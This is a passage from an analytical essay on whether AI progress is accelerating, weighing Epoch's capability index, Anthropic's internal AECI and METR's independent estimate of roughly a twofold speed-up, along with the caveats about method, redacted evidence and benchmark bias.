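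Epoch had also just changed its method, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. If the score of 174 comes from the new version, it isn't strictly comparable with a trend fitted to the old one. A cleaner comparison would refit the whole series with the new method and check whether the trend's predictions are still too low.

Judgements based on a few months of data can also reverse quickly. In mid-August, Claude Fable 5 still held the record at 162.5, two points below the trend. Someone looking for a change of pace might have concluded then that progress was slowing, and three months later that it was speeding up.

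### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, called AECI, and uses it to check whether its models are improving faster. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic has published estimates of the speed-up in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. It estimated at least 1.5 times the earlier pace in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5.

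METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November with an outside estimate. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data. They found that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Globaia explains that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models.

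The interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With models from all developers included, the ratio was only 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall judgement is that the speed-up on well-specified tasks is around two, though it says 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

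According to Epoch's public values, the score of Anthropic's best model rose by 12.9 ECI points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by 22.4 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the comparison stops twelve days earlier, at Claude Opus 4.8, the ratio is only 1.3. These rates are crude because each uses only two endpoints, so one release can change the ratio this much. A fitted line would depend less on the last model.

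Part of Anthropic's speed-up also came from catching up. Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5, while Fable 5 was the best model when it came out. From GPT-5 to Fable 5, the frontier rose by 15 points a year, close to its usual 14. (Including Fable 5.2's score of 174 raises that rate to at least 19, if the two versions of the index are comparable.) A company's own index can therefore show a large acceleration while overall progress continues at nearly the same speed.

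It is also hard to tell a faster pace from a single jump. Suppose a company's models usually improve by 14 points a year, and one year a new idea adds another 7. The models gain 21 points that year, 1.5 times the usual amount, although the pace is the same before and after the jump. Only later models can show whether the larger gains continue. thezvi writes that one could argue from public models alone that Claude Mythos was such a jump, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Those models finished training between July and October 2026, and outsiders can't test them.

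Outsiders can't check most of the other evidence either. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster, and said the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

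The index can't show what caused an acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current one, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of it. METR bases that guess on interviews, internal data and benchmarks, and calls it substantially uncertain. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic credited human efforts for the earlier jump around that model.

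Small differences in these estimates can matter because Anthropic's safety policy refers to them. In August, the company said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Reasonable choices of method give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so a benchmark trend can't settle whether a company is just above or just below 2.

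### Does a steeper line mean faster progress in real work?

Naam accepts that AI is improving but thinks that benchmark trends exaggerate what it can do. He argues that forecasts that use ECI scores to extend METR's time horizons greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He thinks this happens because researchers build benchmarks from tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the messiness of ordinary work. If he is right, adding more benchmarks of the same kind would make the index more precise but would not correct the bias.

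Naam's argument and METR's finding can both be true, because METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has published less detail about real use than OpenAI has. His evidence therefore doesn't test METR's finding of a doubling at Anthropic. To test it, someone would have to measure Anthropic's internal research tasks in the same way over a similar period.

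The speed-up also may not last. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst points out that the ECI accelerated at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help, so AI-assisted research can't explain the change in 2024. He suggests that developers were rapidly expanding new training methods from a very small base, which can't continue indefinitely.

Suppose reinforcement learning used 1% of a company's training compute at first and grew tenfold each year, while the total stayed the same. After two years it would use all of the compute, and from then on it could grow only as fast as the total. The index would rise faster during those two years, but a forecaster couldn't tell from it that the pace was about to drop. Fable 5.2's score shows no sign of such a slowdown so far, but a new source of progress could have replaced the old one without changing the index's slope.
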